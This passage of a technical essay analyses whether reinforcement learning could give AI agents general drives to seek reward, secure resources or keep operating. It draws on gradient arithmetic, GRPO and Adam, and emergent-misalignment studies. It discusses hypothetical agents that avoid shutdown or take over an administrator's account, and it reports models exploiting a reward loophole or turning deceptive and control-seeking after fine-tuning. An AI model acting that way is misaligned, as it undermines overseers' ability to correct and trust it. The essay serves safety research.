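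Another commenter agreed that explicit reasoning about reward might lead a model to effective strategies and let it reuse what it learns, but thought it quite plausible that context-specific drives would make the best strategies easier to notice and learn. An agent that cares about keeping a particular database intact has a better guide to what to back up than one with a vague inclination to secure things. A third point in the comments was that breadth alone doesn't set reward-seeking apart, since arithmetic also generalizes well.

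The safety organization Redwood Research makes a related argument about an AI's motives in *Fitness-Seekers*. The post uses that name for models that aim to do well by whatever measure determines which behavior survives training, such as reward or being chosen for deployment. Schemers also try to do well, but only as a means to some long-term goal. Both have a single aim that applies in every context. The post suggests that training might favor having a single aim because "widely-applicable cognitive patterns get reinforced across more circumstances". The main alternative is a kludge, a patchwork of narrower motives that together earn as much reward. The post says that fitness-seekers could emerge, but that this is far from certain.

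*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an earlier post that introduced the idea, explains in more detail why being rewarded across many tasks might strengthen a behavior. A model has no habit tailored to a new training environment. If it can still identify which action would score well, a general motive to score well can produce that action, and the reward then strengthens the motive. The post compares this to the way language models learn general rules of text instead of memorizing each passage. However, it also notes that developers may use only a few kinds of reward function, in which case one motive for each kind would be enough. The earlier example of five task families, in which no general mode was strongest, had the same structure.

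If a general motive and a patchwork earn equal reward, the reward does not favor either. Geodesic illustrates this with a model of two hidden motives that produce identical behavior in training but different behavior elsewhere. Whichever motive is more common at the start comes to dominate, and the two possible outcomes look the same throughout training. The model has only one task, and Geodesic leaves open how a variety of tasks would change the result. In practice, the patchwork has not disappeared. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misbehavior of current models as "still somewhat incoherent", though increasingly similar to fitness-seeking.

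The drift formula also qualifies Redwood's claim about breadth. A pattern that applies in more circumstances receives more updates, but some come from circumstances where it does worse than average. The fixed starting model in the multiplication task gave its wrong answer everywhere, and training suppressed that answer even when it was accepted on half of the prompts. A pattern gains from breadth only if it outperforms the alternatives in most of the circumstances where it applies, or by a wide margin in some of them.

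Seeking reward meets this condition almost by definition, provided the model is good at it. Building up a reserve of resources helps in some tasks but wastes effort in others, so the case for a single general pattern is stronger for reward-seeking than for a habit of securing options and resources. But an agent that had learned to seek reward could still secure options and resources whenever it judged that they would raise its score, even if training had never made this a habit.

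## How much do rare, high-stakes opportunities count in the gradient?

Securing a resource raises an agent's reward by amounts that vary widely between situations. Extra computing time usually saves a little trouble, but in rare cases a backup saves months of work. If these cases dominated the gradient, an agent could learn from a few large successes to secure resources everywhere. On average, a policy gradient weights a gain by how often it is available, so a rare, large gain can count as much as a common, small one. In practice, the size of training batches, the scaling of rewards and sometimes the optimizer tend to give the common gain more weight.

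### Frequency times stakes

Suppose an agent meets a certain kind of opportunity in a fraction f of its episodes, where an episode is one attempt at a task. The agent takes the securing action with probability π, and doing so raises the episode's total reward by Δ. If z is the log-odds of π, a small increase in z raises expected reward at the rate

f × π(1 − π) × Δ

This is the covariance between reward and a precaution from the previous section, multiplied by the frequency of the opportunity.

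Suppose reserving extra computing time raises reward by 0.05 in one episode out of five. In one episode out of 10,000, the agent sees a warning that the disk with the only copy of a dataset is failing, and copying the data raises reward by 100. Frequency times gain is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 for the common opportunity and 0.0001 × 100 = 0.01 for the rare one. If the agent is equally likely to act in both cases, the two opportunities contribute equally to the expected gradient.

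The factor π(1 − π) can be the first thing to upset this balance. It peaks at 0.25, when the agent secures half the time. If the agent reserves computing time in half of its chances but copies the data after only 1 percent of warnings, the common opportunity contributes about 25 times as much to the gradient. The agent would also copy the data only once in a million episodes, on average.

### What a batch contains

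Training estimates the expected gradient from a limited batch of episodes. A batch of 1,000 contains about 200 instances of the common opportunity but has a 9.5 percent chance of containing the rare one. Most updates therefore include no contribution from the rare opportunity. When a batch does contain it, a single episode contributes a gain of 100, compared with a total of 10 from all the common ones.

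A rough measure of reliability is the number of episodes needed for the average pull to be as large as its random variation. Ignoring the π factor, this is about 1/f episodes, which is 5 for the common opportunity and 10,000 for the rare one.

Rarity is a smaller handicap than that comparison suggests, provided that training lasts long enough and doesn't alter the rewards, because the comparison treats both gains as certain. A gain of 0.05 might mean that the chance of passing a test rises from 50 to 55 percent, in which case luck hides most of the benefit. If the agent secures half the time, the common opportunity then needs about 2,000 episodes. The rare one still needs about 10,000, because a gain of 100 is obvious whenever it occurs.

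Researchers recognized this problem before language models. In *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008) studied rare, damaging events that occur regardless of what an agent does, such as a broken link in a computer network. They assumed a simulator in which they could make these events more frequent. They then gave each simulated event less weight, in proportion to how much more often it occurred, so that the average stayed correct.

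In the failing-disk example, this method could show the warning in one episode out of five instead of one out of 10,000 and multiply the resulting gain by 0.0005. Each warning would then contribute 0.05, the same as an instance of the common opportunity. The expected pull would still be 0.01, but with far less noise.

In one of their tests, a rare event had a probability of 0.001 and a reward of around 10,000, while ordinary rewards were around 1. Their method estimated future reward more accurately than the standard method, even though the standard method got 2,300 times as many steps of experience. In another test, on a simulated telecommunications network, the program itself raised each link's failure rate from once every four years to about once every 54 days. Both tests estimated the value of a fixed policy, so they show how to measure a precaution's value, not whether an agent would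 learn to take it.

Chan, Lampinen and colleagues (2022) examined what agents learn when some situations are much rarer than others in *Zipfian environments for Reinforcement Learning*. In one environment, an agent saw a picture of an object and had to find that object on one of 20 maps. The frequencies of both maps and objects followed a steep power law. A standard agent succeeded 85 percent of the time on the training mix, 69 percent when all maps and objects were equally common, and only 24 percent on the rarest objects in the rarest maps. Also training the agent to reconstruct what it saw raised the last figure to 29 percent.

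Reward-based learning was not the main cause of the poor performance on rare objects. In a related task with two objects, a reinforcement learning agent and a network trained on correct answers both scored 100 percent on the training mix, but only 66 and 64 percent, respectively, on the rarest objects. Every success in these environments earned a similar reward, though, so the experiments do not show whether agents would still neglect rare cases that earned much larger rewards.

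### Capping and standardizing rewards

Large rewards are often reduced before they reach the gradient. DQN, the early algorithm mentioned in connection with Montezuma's Revenge, limits every reward to between -1 and 1 because scores differ greatly between video games. As *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out, the agent then can't distinguish large rewards from small ones. Under this limit, copying the data earns a reward of 1 instead of 100, so its pull falls to a hundredth, while the pull of the common opportunity stays the same.

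Capping can reverse the direction of learning. Suppose the disk fails without warning, so the agent has to make a backup in every episode to be safe, and each backup reduces the reward by 0.001. The average benefit of a backup is 0.01, so training favors making one. If a loss of 100 is capped at 1, the average benefit drops to 0.0001, which is less than the 0.001 reduction, and training discourages the backup.

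However, the cap applies to each reward separately, so an agent that avoids shutdown and then earns 100 rewards of 1 keeps the full 100. Capping therefore weakens the incentive to protect one valuable thing more than it weakens the incentive to stay active.

PopArt, introduced in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016), replaced the cap with continual rescaling, which gives the values the network learns to predict an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) extended this to agents that learn many tasks, to keep tasks with large rewards from dominating the others. Giving each task its own scale removes differences in stakes between tasks but preserves them within a task. If both example opportunities arise in the same task, their pulls remain equal.

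GRPO, which compares a group of attempts at the same prompt, uses a much narrower scale. It gives each attempt the advantage

(reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If half the attempts secure a gain and nothing else affects their reward, the advantages are +1 and −1 whether the gain is 0.05 or 100. The size of the gain cancels out, so the larger opportunity counts for more in the gradient only if it arises more often.

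| Treatment of rewards | Pull of common opportunity | Pull of rare opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Left as they are | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Each reward capped at 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Standardized within each prompt's group | 0.4 | 0.0002 |

The pulls in the table leave out the π factor. In the last row, the rare opportunity's pull is 2,000 times weaker than the common one's only because the opportunity is 2,000 times rarer. The ratio is smaller if other things also affect the reward. For example, if the common gain raises the pass rate from 50 to 55 percent, that gain is only a tenth of a standard deviation, and the rare opportunity's pull is 100 times weaker.

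Standardizing over a whole batch shrinks large rewards much less. One reward of 100 among 1,000 pass-or-fail rewards raises the batch's standard deviation from about 0.5 to about 3.2, so the large reward counts roughly a sixth as much as it would if the standard deviation had stayed at 0.5. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that GRPO biases training by scaling each question's rewards separately, whereas reinforcement learning usually standardizes over a batch. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, subtracts the group average but does not divide by the standard deviation.

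In Dr. GRPO, a gain of 100 again counts for 2,000 times as much as a gain of 0.05, but this helps only if the reward reflects the stakes. Many training tasks for language models use an automatic checker that gives 1 for a correct result and 0 for an incorrect one, regardless of how much the result is worth. The largest possible gain is then 1, so an opportunity that occurs once in 10,000 episodes has a pull of at most 0.0001 before multiplying by the π factor.

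Developers have good reasons to even out rewards. In *GoLongRL*, Lv, Mei and colleagues (2026) trained language models on nine kinds of long-document task, each with its own scoring rule. The average size of the advantages varied across tasks by 0.54 relative to its mean without division by the standard deviation, as in Dr. GRPO, by 0.34 with ordinary GRPO, and by 0.18 with one scale for each kind of task. Their full method, which also gives more weight to successes on hard prompts, raised the average benchmark score from 62.2 to 63.0.

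Removing differences in scale makes sense in their setting, because a ranking score and a word-overlap score differ in scale for reasons unrelated to importance. But the same adjustment would also remove a difference that did reflect importance.

Large rewards can still dominate within a group. When a prompt has several sources of reward, GRPO usually adds them up before standardizing. *CorrGRPO* (2026) notes that correlated rewards with large values can then suppress the signal from smaller ones. If an attempt earns rewards for both finishing the work and protecting something valuable, the reward for protection can outweigh the reward for the work in that prompt's update, but it doesn't give the prompt more influence over the model than other prompts have.

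Equal advantages do not guarantee equal gradients either. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) trained models with GRPO on mixtures of tasks, sampling each task equally often. In one mixture, the squared gradient for simple arithmetic was up to 33 times larger than for harder mathematics, although arithmetic improved least in the second half of training. Rewards, advantages and text length did not explain the difference. A 33-fold difference in the squared gradient means the gradient is about 5.7 times larger, which is too little to make up for a 2,000-fold difference in frequency.

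### Actions the agent seldom tries

Standardization doesn't account for the stakes, but it can help an action that the agent rarely tries. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculated that with pass-or-fail rewards and a very large group, the size of GRPO's update is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the model's chance of success on the prompt. In Dr. GRPO, it is proportional to p(1 − p). When success depends entirely on whether the agent secures something, p equals π.

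If the agent takes the securing action in 1 percent of attempts, the Dr. GRPO update is 4 percent as large as for an action it takes half the time. With GRPO, this rises to 20 percent in a very large group. In groups of eight, a common size, the calculated figure is less than 6 percent, because in most groups the agent never takes the action.

By Bay and Yearick's formula, GRPO's update for a whole prompt is largest when the group is evenly split between successes and failures. The practitioners' guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) instead describes GRPO as putting the most weight on nearly decided prompts, such as those with seven successes and one failure. That is true only of individual advantages. The lone success in a group of eight has an advantage of about 2.6, compared with 1 for a success in an evenly split group.

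In a simulation with 6,000 prompts, GRPO raised the success rate on the hardest quarter to 99 percent in 150 steps, while Dr. GRPO reached 88 percent. Each prompt had its own single parameter, so the result reflects only the weighting, not how training on one prompt affects others.

Groups often produce no update because all their attempts earn the same reward. Bay and Yearick applied their formula to 215,608 mathematics problems, using another model's success rate on each. They estimated that 44 percent of the problems would produce no update with eight attempts each, and 17 percent with 64. That model had failed all 64 attempts on 4 percent of the problems. A method called DAPO draws extra samples to replace groups with identical rewards. This takes more computation but keeps groups that contribute nothing out of the updates, though it doesn't help with problems the model never solves.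 *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) adds that discarding these groups biases the remaining advantages, and that dividing by the standard deviation rescales this bias without removing it.

Liu and colleagues note that reinforcement learning has no reward signal to work from if the model never samples a successful attempt. When π is zero, raising the stake therefore has no effect.

Disasters that strike partway through an episode cause a further problem, because GRPO may compare an attempt in which the disaster happened with attempts in which it didn't. Suppose a disk fails in only one of eight attempts at the same prompt, and the agent has no backup. That attempt earns much less than the rest, and its advantage is about −2.6 however large the loss. Training then discourages everything the agent did in that attempt, including steps unrelated to backups. The group contains no attempt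 in which the disk failed but the agent had a backup, so the lack of a backup stands out as the common factor only over many such groups.

### How Adam treats rare gradients

The Adam optimizer also adjusts the size of each weight's update. It divides a running average of the weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient, so weights whose gradients are usually small still move at a reasonable speed.

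Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, found that a small GPT-2 model trained with stochastic gradient descent made little or no progress on infrequent words, whereas with Adam it made progress on words of every frequency. They found a similar result for images when they added about 10,000 categories of five images each to a standard set of handwritten digits. In a simplified model where each category has its own weight, gradient descent learns each category at a speed proportional to its frequency, while a method that uses only the sign of each gradient learns all categories at the same speed. Adam behaves much like the sign-based method.

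Rare cases count for less when they share a weight with common ones. *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019) gives an example with one adjustable number. Every third step, a large gradient pushes the number in the right direction, and on the other two, small gradients push it the wrong way. The large gradient outweighs the two small ones, so gradient descent finds the right value. With one choice of settings, Adam shrinks the large gradient so much that the number ends up at the worst possible value.

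Their example relies on an unusually short memory for squared gradients. At the usual setting, Adam averages squared gradients over roughly the last 1,000 updates. With batches of 1,000 episodes, the warning about the disk appears about once every ten updates, so Adam scales common and rare gradients by nearly the same amount and preserves their relative sizes. But when an event occurs only once in many thousands of updates, Adam's update rule limits how much it can contribute. A single isolated gradient, however large, can move a weight only about 32 times as far as one ordinary step.

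Adam thus preserves the influence of rare cases on weights that only they use, but can limit their influence on weights they share with common cases. This favors learning a separate behavior for rare cases over using them to shape a general one.

### A larger shared mode or a separate one

Deep linear networks have a direct counterpart to the balance between frequency and stakes. In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) analyzed a model that learns several skills, each for different inputs. Each skill follows an S-shaped curve, as modes do in Saxe and colleagues' theory, and its early growth rate is proportional to its frequency times the size of its target output. After they fitted one parameter to a single skill, the model predicted when a real two-layer network would learn each of five skills of different frequencies.

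In this model, a skill with a target of 0.05 that applies to a fifth of examples starts growing at the same rate as a skill with a target of 100 that applies to one in 10,000. The common skill levels off at 0.05, while the rare one keeps growing toward 100. In reinforcement learning, the stakes affect only how fast a skill is learned, because an agent can do no better than succeed every time, however large the reward.

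Equal growth does not mean that the rare case strengthens a shared mode. The skills that Nam and colleagues study have inputs that do not overlap, and the model learns each skill independently. Different tasks reinforce each other only if their gradients align, so the rare case can add to a shared mode only if its gradient aligns with those of the common cases.

Suppose there are 100 kinds of common opportunity, each with a pull of 0.01, and all reward the same action feature. As in the earlier examples, their input patterns are at right angles and there is no bias term. Together they form a mode with a singular value of 0.1. The next table shows the effect of adding one rare opportunity, depending on its pull and on the cosine between the action it rewards and the common one.

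| Pull of rare opportunity | Cosine with common action | Strongest mode | Second mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.1000 | 0.010 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.1005 | none |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.1000 | 0.100 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1225 | 0.071 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1414 | none |

With a pull of 0.01, the rare opportunity barely changes the shared mode even if it rewards the same action. If the action is unrelated, the opportunity forms a separate mode that is a tenth as strong and takes roughly ten times as long to learn. A pull of 0.1 at a frequency of one in 10,000 would require stakes of 1,000. The opportunity could then strengthen the shared mode by 41 percent or create a second mode just as strong, depending only on the cosine.

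Some high-stakes actions are probably similar to common ones. For example, copying a dataset from a failing disk uses the same commands as an ordinary backup. But taking over an administrator's account to prevent a shutdown has little in common with reserving computing time except its purpose. The highest-stakes opportunities may therefore be the least likely to add to a general habit, unless the network already has a shared representation of their purpose.

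Common opportunities probably influence behavior in rare ones more than the reverse. If the gradients align, common opportunities raise the probability that the agent secures something in the rare situation, even before it has been rewarded there. Suppose warnings appear in one episode in 10,000, and the agent initially copies the data after one warning in 10,000. On average, it would take 100 million episodes to do so once. If ordinary backups raise that probability to one in ten, the wait drops to 100,000 episodes. The high stakes begin to affect training only after the agent has copied the data. A rare opportunity can therefore reinforce a habit that common ones have already formed, but it is unlikely to start one.

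### Opportunities absent from training

Some opportunities never arise in training. An agent that fixes software in a closed test environment, for example, never has a chance to take control of a data center. Opportunities to gain nearly absolute power, the subject of Tarsney's strongest result, don't arise either. The expected gradient from such opportunities is zero, however much the agent could gain. Similarly, a skill with no training examples never grows in Nam and colleagues' model.

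Behavior in rare, high-stakes situations depends on what carries over from common, low-stakes ones. Chan and colleagues ran a small test of this kind of carryover. In a simulated playroom, an agent learned to lift 50 objects, some of them very rarely, and to put objects into boxes. For the harder task, putting, it trained with only the ten most common objects. When it then had to put the ten rarest objects into the correct box, it succeeded 49 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent over all objects. Some of what it learned about putting therefore carried over to other objects, but it was much less reliable than on the training mix, where it succeeded at least 97 percent of the time.

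An agent's habit of securing things could carry over in the same partial way. A high-stakes situation may have tools, file names and instructions like those in thousands of ordinary ones, and the agent may respond to these similarities. But a situation in which the agent could gain real control would usually also have features that were missing from training, such as people who object or rules against the action. Training on routine tasks neither rewards nor penalizes ignoring such objections or rules.

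Training doesn't necessarily teach an agent to take more precautions when more is at stake. If standardization gives every precaution the same advantage, the gradient contains no information about how precautions should vary with the stakes. An agent might then take the same small precaution before a trivial edit and before an irreversible one. It could still take more care when the stakes are higher because of what it learned about emergencies and insurance from its pretraining text. Experiments that vary the stated stakes can test whether it does.

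The frequencies can also change. Chan and colleagues note that an agent influences its own experience, because it returns to whatever has been rewarding and sees less of everything else. A more capable agent may also get further into long tasks and find opportunities that a weaker one never reached.

Developers can also change the frequencies by including simulated emergencies or chances to avoid shutdown in the training tasks. If they present the failing disk in 1 percent of episodes instead of 0.01 percent, without reducing its weight as Frank and colleagues did, its contribution to the average gradient becomes 100 times larger. The direction of that contribution depends on what they reward. For example, rewarding compliance in a simulated shutdown would train the agent against securing its own operation, in a situation that ordinary tasks might never have included.

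## Does training on different tasks change a language model along one direction?

If many tasks strengthen one shared behavior, training on them should change the model along a common direction, meaning a vector in its weights or internal activity along which the behavior varies. Researchers have found such directions for mathematical reasoning, cheating on tests and giving harmful advice. None of their experiments measured whether a model keeps its options open, and hardly any touched on securing resources, so the results apply to those behaviors only by analogy.

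### One component per weight matrix

A language model stores its weights in hundreds of matrices. Subtracting a matrix's values before training from its values afterward gives the change, ΔW. Singular value decomposition splits this change into components, just as it splits a table of correct outputs into modes:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

For an input activity x, the first component adds σ₁(v₁·x)u₁ to the matrix's output. The input vector v₁ determines which activity triggers the change, and the output vector u₁ determines what the change adds.

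In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) took models trained with reinforcement learning and kept only the first component of each change. They scaled it up to the size of the whole change and added it to the original weights. On average, the rebuilt models reached about 99 percent of the fully trained models' accuracy on reasoning benchmarks. This ratio of accuracies slightly overstates how much of the improvement survives. If training raised a model's accuracy from 40 to 53 percent, 99 percent of the final accuracy would be about 96 percent of the gain. The method failed for supervised fine-tuning and for distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's outputs. Those models needed many components to recover their gains.

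The first component also moved in a nearly straight line during training. Cai and colleagues extended that line from the first 40 percent of a run and came within 0.1 to 2.3 points of the fully trained model's average score. A mode in a deep linear network that starts from small weights follows an S-shaped curve instead. Straight-line growth fits better with the regime that Simon and colleagues describe, in which fine-tuning mostly relies on features the model already has.

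This looks like a dominant mode, but it doesn't show that unrelated tasks share one. All the training rewarded correct answers to reasoning problems, so the first component might just hold a habit of working carefully through a problem. In one printed example, the rebuilt model opens its answer to a geometry question with the same chatty sentence as the fully trained model, while the original model starts differently. The model also has hundreds of these components, one per matrix, each with its own trigger, so together they could hold many separate habits.

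The first component is small, too. In *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) found that the other components make up almost all of the change, which is why the first needs enlarging before it has much effect. The others aren't just noise. When Ye and colleagues rebuilt five trained models from the first component alone, four lost about four points on a safety benchmark. The fifth, which had also gone through supervised fine-tuning, gained 21. In another experiment, they discarded all but the first component after every ten steps of training. The model then earned less reward on its training problems but did almost as well on new ones. This would fit if the first component held what the problems had in common and the rest held what was particular to each.

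Zhu and colleagues found tiny cosines between updates for different kinds of task, which suggests that those tasks did not share a first component. In a matrix 2,000 units wide, the first component accounts for at least 1/2,000 of the squared size of the change. If two tasks shared it, the cosine between their updates would be at least 0.0005, about 50 times what Zhu and colleagues found, unless other components pointed in opposite directions and offset it.

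The tasks could still have shared one of the two vectors that make up a component. If two tasks have the same output vector but input vectors at right angles, the cosine between their components is zero, even though both change the model's activity in the same direction. Ye and colleagues found signs of this asymmetry when they compared the first component of ordinary training with the result of training that allowed only one component per matrix. The overall match was close to zero, but the output vectors were consistently more similar than the input vectors. An agent's precautions could likewise share an output vector, even if each task triggered it differently.

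Reinforcement learning doesn't always produce such concentrated changes. In models that control robots, *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found them in only one specialized part of the network. The changes to the attention layers and other main layers were spread over many components.

The leading direction can also shift during training. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with and without a loophole that let it earn reward without solving them. They compared the main output vectors at step 20 with those at step 80. Without the loophole, the average similarity was about 0.8. When the model learned to exploit the loophole, the average was roughly 0.2 lower, and the similarity in some layers fell below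 0.1.

The drift could be only a symptom, since a model that changes its strategy halfway through training would probably change direction too. But Deng and colleagues also restricted the updates to output directions found during a short period of clean training. The model's true score fell to zero by the end of the second pass through the data under ordinary training, but stayed at 0.51 when only one direction per matrix was permitted. Solving the problems and exploiting the loophole therefore seem to depend on partly different directions, even though both earn reward on the same tasks. The study is preliminary and covers one model, but it suggests that a habit of securing resources need not share a direction with competence just because training rewards them together.

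### Narrow lessons with broad effects

The best-studied case of shared structure across unrelated tasks is emergent misalignment, broad bad behavior that appears after someone fine-tunes a model on a narrow set of bad examples. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they trained models to write code with security flaws. The models then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. When the researchers presented the same code in the training prompts as material for a security course, the broad misbehavior largely disappeared.

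Other researchers have since produced the effect by training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. These topics have little in common, so they are a useful test of whether separate tasks train one thing. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) summarizes two earlier results. Soligo and colleagues (2025) found that separately trained models converge on nearly the same direction in their internal activity. Arturi and colleagues (2025) found that training on different topics also changes similar small sets of directions in the weights. Nadaf measured three such models and found that an index of how far their activity had shifted in the same direction was 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random weight changes.

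The models could share a direction and still compute their answers differently. So Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from one position in the text to another. They fine-tuned three copies of a three-billion-parameter model, one on each kind of bad advice. They then copied the output of one head at a time from a fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this moved the original's internal activity toward misalignment.

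Three heads appeared among the top five in all three models. If each top five were a random draw from the 368 candidates, the chance of any head appearing in all three lists would be about one in a thousand. But some heads may influence nearly everything a model writes, so the overlap is weaker evidence than these odds imply. Resetting the heads to their original behavior is a better test. Haseeb and Tahir did this for the top five heads in each model and, for comparison, for ten random sets of five from the same layers. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

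| Training data | All heads fine-tuned | Top five heads reset | Random heads reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The top five heads in each model include two that the three models don't all share, so the table overstates the effect of the common heads. Haseeb and Tahir tested the three common heads separately by transplanting their outputs from one fine-tuned model into another. The transplants restored 59 to 119 percent of the heads' original effect on which of two prepared answers the model preferred, so the heads are partly interchangeable. But the experiments used only nine prompts, and more than half of the medical model's misalignment remained after the reset.

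### Why the broad lesson is easier to learn

In *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*, Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues (2026) address why a model that learns to give bad medical advice doesn't remain a good financial adviser, though it could. In Nadaf's summary, they describe broad misalignment as a solution that training reaches easily. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for a narrower solution. They found no strong case of a model that fit the bad examples equally well and behaved better elsewhere.

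A small linear example suggests why. Suppose two weights can make a model's medical advice careless. One acts on a general feature, which is active with strength k in every request for advice. The other acts on a medical feature, which is active with strength 1 in medical requests only. Both weights start at zero, and training on bad medical advice continues until their combined effect is 1. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the strength of its feature, so the general feature ends up with this share of the effect:

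k² / (1 + k²)

The same share appears in financial advice, because the general feature is active there too. Half of the carelessness carries over if k is 1, 90 percent if k is 3, and 10 percent if k is one third. The carelessness spreads because the model already represents the general feature more strongly than it represents the topic, and because nothing in the training data penalizes the spread.

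If the training data also included good financial advice, the general weight would return to zero by the end of training, and the medical weight alone would produce the bad medical advice. In a typical emergent misalignment experiment, every training example shows the bad behavior, which is like setting universality to 1 in the multiplication experiment. By contrast, an agent's training also includes tasks that weaken a habit of securing things, so emergent misalignment experiments probably overstate how far such a habit would spread.

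The timing also differs from what the linear theory predicts. If the broad tendency were a dominant mode, the model should learn it first, but *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models master the narrow task before they become broadly misaligned. Stopping training early avoided the misalignment in most cases and kept over 90 percent of the performance on the task.

Nadaf's measurements offer a possible reconciliation. The first training step on insecure code already makes misaligned answers to unrelated questions slightly more likely, and its effect on each question helps predict how far the probabilities will move over the next few hundred steps. The broad tendency may begin to grow at once but take longer to become strong enough to change what the model writes. However, most of the movement was not specific to bad intent, since the first step on the same code with an educational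 purpose had nearly the same effect. The difference between the two effects was about 7 percent of what they had in common.

### How much one dimension explains

Emergent misalignment is also less regular than the early results suggested. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that it appeared consistently in only 2 of 12 open-source models. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. At first, a small number of good examples appeared to erase the misalignment almost immediately. When the experimenters removed a superficial difference between the datasets, the models again cycled repeatedly between misalignment and recovery. Cosines between weight changes sometimes shifted during these cycles, but they did not reliably shift when the behavior did.

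Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, give the most direct estimate of how many dimensions the behavior has. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and measured changes in eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception, flattery, discrimination and dangerous advice. The usual single score, the share of misaligned answers to eight standard questions, explained about 60 percent of the variation in the eight behaviors.

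A single dimension therefore accounts for much of the change, but not all of it. Domingues and colleagues found 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores. In a typical pair, the behavior that differed most differed by 0.28 on a scale from 0 (no change from the original model) to 1 (the worst possible result). That is four times the difference they would expect from measurement noise. Gemma-4-31B changed very little overall but became much more deceptive. Part of the common dimension may also reflect how strongly each model responds to fine-tuning of any kind. Qwen3.8-27B, for instance, barely changed on any dataset, possibly because the fine-tuning method left most of its information-mixing layers unchanged.

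None of the eight behaviors involves keeping options open or securing resources. However, Domingues and colleagues cite a related finding by Wang and colleagues (2025) that models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice mostly gave harmful recommendations. Seeking control may therefore depend on what a model is trained on and not always accompany misalignment.

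### A direction the model already had

All of Haseeb and Tahir's models started from one checkpoint (a saved version of a model), and all of Nadaf's started from another. Models that start from the same checkpoint may share a direction because it was there before fine-tuning. In that case, the shared direction would be evidence about the checkpoint, but little evidence about whether the training tasks have anything in common.

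Nadaf tested this by looking for the direction in advance. The model wrote an answer under neutral instructions, then read it twice, once with the speaker described as dangerously reckless and once with the speaker described as careful. Because the words were identical, the difference in internal activity reflected the kind of person the model took to be speaking. Nadaf did this for four subjects, including programming, and kept the four main directions for each. The sets for two subjects overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with 0.0008 for random directions.

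When Nadaf removed these directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero. Removing random directions left it at 27.5 percent. Adding the directions to the original model's activity, without fine-tuning, made up to 45.4 percent of its answers misaligned.

The removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice. It may have left the model unable to represent a reckless adviser at all, in which case the experiment doesn't isolate why training on that advice causes broader misalignment. Removing the directions after fine-tuning eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. Nadaf extracted the directions from a model that had already been trained to follow instructions, so either pretraining or instruction training could have created them.

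Blocking the same directions in the weight updates made almost no difference: 26.6 percent of answers were misaligned, compared with 26.7 percent without the block. Fine-tuning can evidently move a model's activity along a shared direction through weight changes in other directions. The tiny cosines between reinforcement learning updates therefore don't rule out a shared internal signal, since two tasks could strengthen the same signal through nearly unrelated weight changes.

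Nadaf also tested the central claim of the argument from repeated reinforcement, that a wider range of tasks strengthens a shared tendency. Nadaf varied the number of subjects while keeping the total amount of bad training data fixed. Spreading the data over four subjects raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 128.2 units. Adding the weight changes from four single-subject models raised it by 115.6, and an equally varied mixture of harmless data raised it by 115.2. Variety in the bad data therefore contributed about 13 units, or a tenth of the total.

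Even that modest effect depends on how it is measured. When Nadaf subtracted the change in the probability of good answers, the four-subject model scored below the sum of the single-subject models, though still above the harmless mixture. The four-subject model's written answers were misaligned 26.9 percent of the time, compared with an average of 15.4 percent for the single-subject models, a difference that could be due to chance. A mixture of two subjects, programming and finance, reached 41 percent. The choice of subjects may matter more than their number, as it does in the linear theory when tasks fall into families.

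Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, proposes another reason why fine-tuning on different tasks has a common effect. On this account, training on bad examples erodes the model's earlier alignment training. In Giordani's main example, the aligned model gave a harmful reply a very low probability, while the model fine-tuned on insecure code gave it about the same probability as the base model, which had no alignment training. Nadaf's data offer some support, because a first training step on ordinary, harmless conversation moved the model toward misaligned answers slightly more than a first step on insecure code did.

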